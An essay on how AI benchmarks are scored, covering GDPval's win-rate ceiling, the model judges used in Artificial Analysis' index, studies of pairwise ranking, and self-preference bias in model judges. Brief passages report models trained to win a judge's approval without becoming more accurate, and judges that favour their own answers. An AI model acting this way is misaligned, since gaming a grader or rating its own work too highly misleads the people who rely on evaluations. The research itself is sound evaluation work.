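GDPval scores rose quickly. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it reported that the model won or tied 84.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, GPT-5.5 Pro 82.3%, GPT-5.4 Pro 82.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro beat the standard GPT-5.5 on the web-search and mathematics tests in the same table, but not on GDPval. If each of the 220 public tasks counted as one result, the 4.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would be only 1.3 standard errors. More gradings per task would measure the gap more precisely, but the models' scores are already close.

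A win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, and the gap between two models' win rates shrinks long before they reach that ceiling. GDPval has this ceiling too, although Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as having no upper limit because it uses a win rate. Suppose one model is exactly as good as the expert it is compared with, and another is 100 Elo points better. They win 50% and 64% of the time, and about 260 comparisons with the expert for each model would reliably detect the difference. If both models improve by 600 points, they are still 100 points apart, but they win 96.9% and 98.3% of the time, and each model needs about 2,800 comparisons. Comparing the two models directly takes about 134 comparisons in both cases.

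Grading mistakes lower the maximum score further. If graders pick the worse piece of work 10% of the time, the maximum is 90%. Counting ties as successes raises the maximum, since a model could score 100% by matching the expert on every task.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human expert with increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis already compares models with each other on GDPval's tasks, and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing models with each other can still separate those that nearly always beat the expert, but a 45-point gap doesn't show whether either model does the job as well as a professional.

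## How far have model judges replaced answer keys?

An expert grading for GDPval takes more than an hour to make one comparison. Language models are much faster and cheaper, and evaluators have often used them as judges instead since 2023. Three early benchmarks made the practice popular.

| Benchmark | Judge | Compared with | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023), 80 two-part questions | GPT-4 | Another model's answer, or nothing (a score from 1 to 10) | 85% of verdicts, not counting ties; two people agreed on 81% |
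| AlpacaEval (2023), 805 instructions | GPT-4, later GPT-4 Turbo | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model; later GPT-4 Turbo | 69% of verdicts; people agreed with each other on 66% |
| Arena-Hard (2024), 500 prompts from Arena | GPT-4 Turbo | An early version of GPT-4 | 89% of pairs of models in the same order as on Arena |

The first two percentages measure agreement on single verdicts, while Arena-Hard's measures agreement on the ranking of whole models, which is easier to get right because errors on single prompts partly cancel out. On all three benchmarks, the judge agreed with people about as well as could be expected, given how often people disagree with each other. That made model judges look like a cheap replacement for human voters. Whether they could also replace answer keys depends on what the judge has to do.

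### Three jobs for a model judge

A model judge's simplest job is to check a response against an answer key, which still determines what is correct. A program that looks for identical text would mark "0.5" wrong if the key has "one half". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the judge gets the question, the response and the reference answer. Under its instructions, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it must not solve the problem and must only decide whether the two answers match.

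The choice of judge usually matters little here. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that it had replaced the three older models that judged three of its tests with one newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. According to the announcement, most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. The three tests made up only 30% of the index, so a one-point change in the index could mean a change of about 3 points on the tests themselves, and a 2.7-point change could mean 9. That isn't negligible for a few models, though some of the change may come from the same update's new grading of a banking test.

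A model judge can also mark work against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance by people. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. In Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-5.6 Luna judges one criterion at a time, and an attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task. A criterion that requires a specific figure works much like an answer key, while one that requires a clear explanation would leave more to the judge.

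Rubrics can miss errors that nobody thought to list. The judge for GDP.pdf isn't given the source documents, so it may miss a false claim that none of the criteria cover. Artificial Analysis had the same problem with Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work with 44 to 90 criteria per task. In studies by Harvey, the legal AI company that created the tasks, experts said that invented facts were a main reason for preferring one of two otherwise thorough responses. The test now checks separately for invented facts, and one serious invented fact reduces the score for the task to zero.

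The third job is to choose between two outputs by preference alone, with no reference answer or rubric. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports that this works badly for mathematics. GPT-4 judged wrongly in 14 of 20 cases when it compared answers directly, but in only 3 of 20 when it also had a separately worked-out solution.

Only this third use does away with the answer key completely, so a benchmark that uses a model judge may still have one.

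### GDPval-AA and the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. At the end of 2025 the index consisted of ten tests, all scored with answer keys or programs. Version 4.0, from January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which discloses that the AI researcher Andrew Ng has invested in the company, reports a top AIME score of 96.88%.

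Two of the three replacements also have correct answers. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses, and CritPt consists of unpublished physics problems, on which the best model scored 11.6%. The third, GDPval-AA, uses the 220 public tasks from OpenAI's GDPval but has no human graders. Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' work on the same task and judged it a win, a loss or a tie, and Artificial Analysis turned the results into Elo ratings. The top score on the index fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reports. Part of that drop came from the new tests with correct answers rather than from the switch to comparison.

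Gemini 3.1 Pro later took over as the judge. On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of the index and a second version of GDPval-AA, with three main changes:

- A panel of three frontier models replaced the single judge.
- Models could take up to 250 turns to complete a task, up from 100.
- The rating scale now had human experts at 1000 points.

Artificial Analysis draws one judge from a panel of three to decide each comparison. The judge sees the task, the reference files and both submissions, which appear in random order without the models' names. Early comparisons cover a wide range of opponents, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are the most informative. Since September the judges have been Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

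### Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, criticised both versions of GDPval-AA. In April 2026 he argued that having Gemini judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-written article. He wanted people to stop reporting the benchmark. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Mollick's view as being that you have to pay for human judges to get good data. Mowshowitz disagrees and calls the benchmark "noisy but fine". When the second version came out in June, Mollick objected that it still used AI judges and public questions, and that it was unclear how the human rating had been established, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026).

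Artificial Analysis does not appear to have replied to Mollick directly. The notes to *Artificial Analysis*, a podcast interview with its founders from January 2026, mention that the company had tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively and found no bias towards the model's own work. They predate his first post by three months and answer only part of his criticism.

OpenAI built an experimental automated grader for GDPval, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that it agrees with human experts about 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. A model judge with similar agreement would produce a noisy but informative ranking after enough comparisons. However, OpenAI's grader is not one of the judges in GDPval-AA, and errors that a judge makes consistently don't average out.

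His point about the human rating is stronger. GPT-5.5 had 1531 points on the June scale, 531 more than the human expert's 1000. That lead implies a score of about 95% against the expert, with ties counted as half a win. OpenAI reported only 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on GDPval, even with ties counted as full wins, which corresponds to a lead of at most 300 points. The two evaluations gave the model different tools and instructions, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a reader who took 1000 points to mean "as good as a professional" could have been seriously misled about the size of the lead.

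In the autumn Artificial Analysis stopped tying the scale to human experts. It now sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600 points. In October it removed GDPval-AA from the index, though it still publishes the results separately. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page lists the top three models at 1866, 1857 and 1856 points, each with a margin of error of about 26, so the benchmark doesn't show which of them is best.

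### How AA-Briefcase works

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis added in September 2026, is the comparison test that remains in the index. Its tasks are private, which deals with one of Mollick's objections. Artificial Analysis said in its September 4 announcement that it was using more private tests to prevent gaming.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page describes four business projects, each several weeks long, with 91 tasks and thousands of input files in total. A model might have to search through chat messages, spreadsheets and interview transcripts to write a memo or build a presentation. It works without internet access for up to 500 turns and then submits its files. The rating comes from five steps:

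1. **Rubric checks.** A model judge decides whether a submission passes each of a list of criteria, such as using the right evidence or reaching the right conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share the work, and the same judge always handles the same check, so that models face equal strictness.
2. **Comparison of the analysis.** A judge sees two models' submissions for the same task and decides which has the deeper and better-supported analysis, or declares a tie. The judge comes from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.
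3. **Comparison of the presentation.** A judge from the same panel decides which submission looks more professional. Because this is a separate verdict, good design doesn't have to count as good analysis, although a judge may still let one influence the other.
4. **Synthetic matches.** A program compares models' rubric results and records wins and losses, as if the models had played against each other. This puts the rubric results on the same scale as the comparisons.
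5. **Fitting the ratings.** Artificial Analysis fits ratings for the rubric, the analysis and the presentation, and combines them into one Elo rating.

The fitting step uses Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges. It is mathematically equivalent to the formula Aczel and colleagues use for careless raters, but expresses the quality of the judging as η = (1 + q) / 2. A judge with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, and one with η = 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

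If one model is really 100 points better than another and η is 0.9, the better model should win 64% of the time but wins only 61%, which the ordinary formula converts to a lead of 79 points. Crowd-BT corrects for this and recovers the full 100. The correction mostly widens the gaps between models, and Artificial Analysis reports that the order hardly changed when it introduced the method.

Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgements, separately for analysis and presentation. Without ground truth, this estimate can measure how consistent the verdicts are but not whether they are right. If all three judges overrate the same kind of report, their verdicts will be consistent and η will be high. The synthetic matches need no allowance for inconsistent verdicts because a program decides them, but the model judges that marked the individual checks can still be wrong.

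Artificial Analysis also caps the final rating when adding it to the index. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a model gains nothing from a rating above 2,500. The current leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has 1,811. A lead of 100 Elo points in AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. The company may change the range as models improve.

### What the index rests on now

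Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine evaluations. None of the ten from the end of 2025 remains in its original form. In the table, "tests" means programs that check the result of a model's work.

| Evaluation | Weight | What decides the score | Does a model judge take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | Tests | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computing tasks) | 10% | Tests | No |
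| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | Tests | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | Answer key, checked by a grading program | No |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | Answer key | Yes, to check for a match |
| HLE-Diamond (revised Humanity's Last Exam) | 10% | Answer key | Yes, to check for a match |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software projects) | 15% | Tests and a rubric | Yes, for the rubric |
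| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Rubric | Yes |
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | Pairwise comparisons and a rubric | Yes |

Model judges take part in five of the nine evaluations, which carry 60% of the index's weight. In two of the five, with 25% of the weight, they only check answers against a key. These two and the four evaluations without model judges make up the 65% of the index decided by tests and answer keys alone. Pairwise Elo carries 15%, but only part of that reflects free choices between two outputs, because AA-Briefcase's rating also includes rubric results.

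FrontierCode shows why evaluators sometimes add a judge even when they have tests. It measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Tests can establish that the code works, but maintainers may also care about qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as readability. A change that fails any essential check scores zero, so the judge's approval can't make up for code that doesn't work.

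The weight of comparison has gone down as well as up.

| Version of the index | Tests and answer keys only | Rubrics, alone or with tests | Pairwise Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (September 2025) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 4.2 (September 2026) | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 65% | 20% | 15% |

Model judges have replaced answer keys in about a third of the index. Tests with answer keys lost 35 percentage points of its weight in just over a year, but more than half of that weight now goes to evaluations that use rubrics and don't compare models. Harder tests with answer keys replaced most of the saturated ones. For example, GPQA Diamond left the index in September, and the revised HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam in October.

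These weights don't show exactly how much each method affects the ranking. If the leading models score nearly the same on an evaluation, it barely affects their order, whatever its weight. The weights also reflect one company's choices about what to measure, and they change every few months.

Artificial Analysis' methodology page lists 14 additional evaluations outside the index, and only two of them, GDPval-AA and Code2Video-AA, use pairwise comparison by model judges. Code2Video-AA, a test of short promotional videos, still relies on a single judge, Gemini 4 Argon. At least four use rubrics, including HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 marks responses to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Arena's main leaderboards depend entirely on comparisons made by people.

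## Do rankings from comparisons agree with rankings by accuracy?

Comparison is most useful when there is no answer key, but then nobody can check whether the resulting ranking is right. Researchers can test the method on benchmarks that do have answer keys by hiding the keys from the judge and checking whether its comparisons rank the models in the same order as accuracy does. Remeli and Hardt did this in June 2026, and the two rankings mostly agreed.

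### Five benchmarks with the answers hidden

They used MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (math word problems), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For the comparisons, they removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. This gives a judge more to assess than a single letter, including style, which could mislead it. They left out questions that make no sense without options, such as picking the odd one out.

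The judge, itself a language model, saw two answers to a question and had to choose the one it was more confident was correct. Arena's voters can instead reward whatever they like. Remeli and Hardt collected between 5,000 and 115,000 comparisons per benchmark and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 10 to 27 models. They then measured the share of model pairs that this ranking ordered differently from the accuracy ranking. A random ranking gets 50% of pairs wrong on average. As a baseline, the same judge also marked each answer individually, again without the answer key.

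The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Models | Pairs in the wrong order, by comparison | Pairs in the wrong order, by direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20.0% | 38.2% |

On the first four benchmarks, comparison ranked 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. Direct marking did slightly better on all four, though by only one pair each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The judge itself is fairly good at these four tests, but it answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly. On SimpleQA, direct marking ranked 21 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11 for comparison.

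*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason why direct marking can fail. A judge that marks answers against its own accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if its own is different. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. A judge that can't produce the right answer may still be able to pick the more plausible of two.

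### Weak judges

Four of the five judges in the study answered fewer than 10% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Pairs in the wrong order, by comparison | Pairs in the wrong order, by direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it (Google) | 9.6% | 38% | 17% |

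Comparison did better with three of the four, but this is weaker support than it sounds. The lead for gpt-oss-120b is only one or two pairs of models. For phi-4, comparison was better only because direct marking was very poor. With 11 models, the share of wrong pairs in a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so neither 42% nor gemma's 38% is better than guessing.

The test also slightly favoured comparisons over direct marking. Some models often declined to answer. Remeli and Hardt removed these cases from the comparisons, but a judge marking answers directly had to recognise them. phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which penalised cautious models in a ranking that was supposed to count only attempted answers.

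The exception, gemma, was a lenient marker that accepted 91% of attempted answers. It rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from each of the three least accurate models, but only 1% to 2% from each of the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt say its errors happened to align with the true ranking. A marker doesn't need to be right about most answers to rank models, as long as it rejects the weaker models' answers more often.

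The other benchmarks provide better evidence for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, phi-4 got 4.5% of pairs wrong by comparison and 55% by direct marking, and comparison was also more accurate on the other three. With o3, the strongest judge, direct marking was slightly better on average. Direct marking therefore has little downside when the judge is known to be good at the task, but comparison is safer when the judge's quality is unknown.

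### Why uninformative pairs do little harm

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. A short calculation shows why the ranking can survive this. Suppose models A and B have accuracies a and b. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks the right answer with probability c. A share s of the pairs are both right or both wrong, and on those A wins with probability ½ + δ, where δ is any advantage that A gets from style or other cues. Then

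P(A wins) = ½ + (c − ½)(a − b) + sδ

Questions that both models get right cancel out, so only the difference in accuracy matters. If the judge has no systematic preference on the uninformative pairs, δ is zero, and the more accurate model wins more often whenever c is above ½. The uninformative pairs then add noise, which more comparisons can average out.

If model A is 80% accurate and model B is 60% accurate, with independent errors, both are right or both are wrong on about 56% of questions. These pairs are uninformative, and their share is close to that in the study. If a judge picks the correct answer in 90% of the other pairs and splits the uninformative ones evenly, A wins 58% of all comparisons. If the judge is also biased against A's style and picks A in only 45% of the uninformative pairs, A still wins 55% overall.

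Comparing models can't reveal that all of them are bad at a task, because accuracies of 6% and 4% give the same term (c − ½)(a − b) in the formula as accuracies of 96% and 94%.

### The repeated-text experiment

When Remeli and Hardt built rankings from the uninformative pairs alone, only about 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order on average, so the judges must have noticed something that goes along with accuracy rather than choosing at random. Length and formatting apparently don't explain this, since correcting for style and self-preference barely changed the rankings.

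One cue was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps going, repeating a phrase or inventing new questions and answering them. An automated check flagged echo in 65% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard. Rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

To test whether echo itself influenced the judge, they took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo and added it to one answer by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge, o3, preferred the first answer in 65% of the original pairs, in 29% when the first answer had the repeated text, and in 81% when the second had it. Nothing else had changed, so the repetition must have caused the difference.

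In 108 pairs with exactly one right answer, the repetition made a difference of 7 points instead of 52, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. This is probably because the judge was asked about correctness and could identify the right answer, so it didn't rely on other cues. However, the interval extends to 21 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The judge was also a strong one, and a judge that can't identify the right answer may well rely on appearance in these pairs too.

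### What happens when models are nearly equal?

Saturation is a harder case than any of these. Suppose the two models' accuracies are 96% and 94% instead of 80% and 60%. About 90% of pairs are now uninformative, and with the same judge, correctness gives A a lead of only 0.8 points. If a small preference for B's style means A wins 49% of the uninformative pairs instead of 50%, B comes out ahead.

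Even without such a preference, detecting A's lead would take about 41,000 comparisons by Lee's rule of thumb. With an answer key, the evaluator would need only about 2,500 questions, because they could see which questions both models got right and ignore them. Allowing the judge to declare ties would recover some of this advantage.

The models in the study varied widely in ability. The initial list for most of the benchmarks ranged from models with about a billion parameters or fewer to Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about evaluating search systems, points out that a varied set of systems makes high agreement easier to reach, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Echo may have made agreement easier to reach in the same way, since it separates tiny models from good ones but can't separate two models that both stop when they should.

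Remeli and Hardt also removed models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. They then reran GSM8K without this filter, which increased the number of models from 27 to 41. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose only from about 7% to 9%. This is reassuring about the overall ranking but is weak evidence about close pairs. Each restored model was within a point of some other model, but it was also paired with dozens of models that were easy to tell apart from it. Close pairs could therefore be a small part of the 820 pairs in the rerun, and the judge could have guessed on many of them without much effect on the overall error rate.

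The comparisons of correct solutions in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* come closer to a test of saturation. In coding, predictions based on these comparisons beat the baseline for all six proprietary models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the models' reasoning hidden. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, where a solution includes a long record of actions, but not in science or mathematics. The researchers chose models to span a range of abilities, so this study also doesn't show that a judge can distinguish models of nearly equal ability.

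Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained to win the judge's comparisons. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that such training can raise a judge's approval without raising accuracy.

### When the error is hard to see

The quantity c in the formula, how often a judge recognises the right answer, can be measured directly. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench*, a test of 350 answer pairs, to measure it. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, so differences in style give the judge little help.

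Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its verdict changed. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when it had to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 80.9%. Random guessing would score only 25%, because a judge had to be right in both orders. GPT-4o therefore judged these pairs poorly but better than chance, although Tan and colleagues describe its result as hardly better than random guessing.

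The models were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6%. Judging and solving accuracy differed much more within individual subjects. In coding, Claude solved 88% of the problems but picked the right program in only 64% of pairs, while in mathematics it was somewhat better at judging than at solving. Judges also had more trouble recognizing errors they were prone to make themselves. On a second set of pairs, made from Claude's own answers, Claude's judging accuracy fell to 44.8%.

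Judges have improved a lot since then. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports JudgeBench scores of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 when both reason before deciding, and 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. These scores average over the two orders, so they are not strictly comparable with the older ones. The top two are less than one standard error apart, so JudgeBench is itself close to saturated. Its wrong answers come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a high score doesn't show that a judge can spot the errors of today's best models.

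Subramanian also tested 14 fast models that return a probability without writing out any reasoning. On their own, they scored between 67% and 85%. GPT-5.6 then wrote a short reference answer for each question without seeing the answer key, and the fast models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. With these reference answers, 11 of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%. This suggests that a judge's accuracy on hard questions depends mainly on whether the judge, or something it can consult, can solve them.

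These findings are consistent with Remeli and Hardt's. Given enough comparisons, a judge that recognises the right answer only 60% of the time can still rank models with very different accuracies, but any single verdict from it is weak evidence.

### Weighting judges of unequal reliability

Rankings can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models judge the comparisons behind 4,000 Arena votes on nine systems, then compared each model's ranking with the voters' ranking. Of the 36 pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two differently from the voters. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently, not far from the 18 expected by chance. A majority vote of all five models differed from the voters on four pairs, more than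 Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone. The human votes are not ground truth, and the larger Claude models may have had good reasons to disagree with them. But the five judges can't all be right, and an evaluator without human votes would not know which to trust.

Several methods try to work this out from the comparisons themselves. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a parameter γₖ that multiplies the difference between two models' strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula:

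P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here s is the logarithm of a model's strength. A judge with a large γ can distinguish models of similar strength, while one with a γ near zero chooses almost at random. The method estimates all the strengths and γs together by maximum likelihood. If one judge's verdicts are evenly split while most other judges consistently prefer the same model, the fit gives that judge a low γ, so its verdicts have little influence on the ranking.

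Crowd-BT, the method behind AA-Briefcase, instead assumes that a judge guesses on a fixed share of comparisons. The two assumptions give different results when one model is much better. Suppose a judge picks the better model only 57% of the time, instead of the expected 64%, when the true lead is 100 Elo points. At a lead of 400 points, this judge would be right 76% of the time under Xu and colleagues' formula and 71% under Crowd-BT. As the lead grows, the judge's accuracy approaches 100% under Xu and colleagues' formula but never exceeds about 76% under Crowd-BT. Xu and colleagues argue that their version suits language models better, because these models rarely answer at random but differ in how well they notice small differences.

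Ignoring differences in judge quality can make a ranking look more certain than it is. In simulations, the ordinary formula's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths less often as comparisons were added, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate. On early Arena data with ten model judges, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though its lead over the next model was much smaller than the margin of error. In another test with six poor judges and two good ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That result is less convincing because the reference came from the same weighted method applied to more data.

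As with Crowd-BT, this method doesn't require the judges to be right. Suppose model A is more accurate and model B writes longer answers. Three judges like length and choose B 70% of the time, while a fourth checks the facts and chooses A 70% of the time. The method would rank B first and give the fourth judge almost no weight. Xu and colleagues say that γ measures agreement with the fitted ranking, not correctness, and that their model assumes judges' errors are independent. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar parameter with the judges' stated probabilities instead of their verdicts. They found that it closely tracks the judge's consistency, measured by how rarely the judge's preferences form cycles.

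A larger panel doesn't remove this problem. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that there are limits to what can be learned about the true ranking from judges' scores, however the scores are combined. To find out that the fourth judge was right, an evaluator would need some answers whose correctness is known independently of the judges.

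## When does grading by models become circular?

A judge's approval is good evidence for an answer only if the judge would probably have detected a mistake in it. If the judge shares the errors or preferences of the model it grades, its approval adds little evidence, and the grading is circular. This can happen in four ways: a judge can favour its own answers, make the same mistakes as other models, grade models trained on its outputs, or supply the scores that developers train their models to raise.

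### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model that usually picks its own answer when judging may be right to do so. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output even to better human work, but on many tasks nobody knows for certain which answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore used mathematics, knowledge and coding questions with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The key cases were pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

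On the mathematics questions, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in such a pair, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs and it picks that answer in all 96. If it also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four, only about 3.4 of its 99.4 picks are wrong. The model's preference for its own answers was therefore mostly justified, even though it was very bad at catching its own mistakes.

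Even the undeserved votes may not be self-preference. Models often have trouble judging answers to questions they get wrong themselves, so a judge might have picked a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control group to test this. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 62%, of which 19 points remained after subtracting the control. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the subtraction reduced 33% to slightly below zero. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

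This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated self-preference. But the control also subtracts any favour a judge shows to other models with similar errors, and such favour makes grading circular too. Most of the models tested were fairly weak by current standards.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested current ones. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

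bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model that writes good answers doesn't look biased just for ranking them highly. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The average ranks in the table follow from the published biases and win rates.

| Judge | Its own ranking of its answers | The other judges' ranking of them | Bias |
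|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but this was mostly deserved, since the other judges also put it first overall. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked its own answers highly, but few of the other judges did.

Any one judge could be right about its own answers when the others are wrong, because the other judges' average isn't medical truth. But the eight judges can't all be right, since ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5 and they gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4. On average, they ranked their own answers about one position too high.

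Judges probably respond to style more than to names. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the sets were unnamed, but judges scored sets higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another model's, even if the labels were false. The two studies disagree about the effect of names, perhaps because judges had little else to go on in the story task. Hiding names is still sensible, but judges can still respond to style in ordinary text.

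### Rubrics, swapped answers and reasoning

A rubric gives the judge less room for taste. To find out how much this helps, Pombal, Rei and Martins turned two automatically marked tests into rubrics (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). One consists of instructions such as "no commas", and the other of test programs for code. A program can check every criterion, so the researchers could tell when a judge had passed a response that should have failed.

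On the instruction test, self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than in pairwise comparison but did not disappear. It was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. On the coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly and so made few errors of any kind. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15 wherever there were failures to compare.

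HealthBench's criteria for medical conversations leave more to the judge. After correcting for general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 points out of 100 more than a majority vote of five judges did, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11 more. Two Llama judges were, if anything, less lenient with their own answers. Judges favored their own answers more on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. On the instruction test, removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias, so evaluators can use disagreement to find criteria that need rewriting.

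In the study by Ansari and colleagues, a rubric barely changed the bias, which was 1.22 positions with it and 1.26 without. But the judges scored five broad qualities and then ranked the answers freely, so their rankings didn't have to match their scores. A rubric helps more if it determines the result.

Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position bias. Chen and colleagues had each judge compare every pair twice, once in each order. An answer won if both verdicts named it, or if one named it and the other was a tie. If the verdicts named different winners, the result was a tie. Swapping doesn't remove self-preference, since a judge can favour its own answer in both positions. Correcting for position did not change the average bias that Ansari and colleagues measured.

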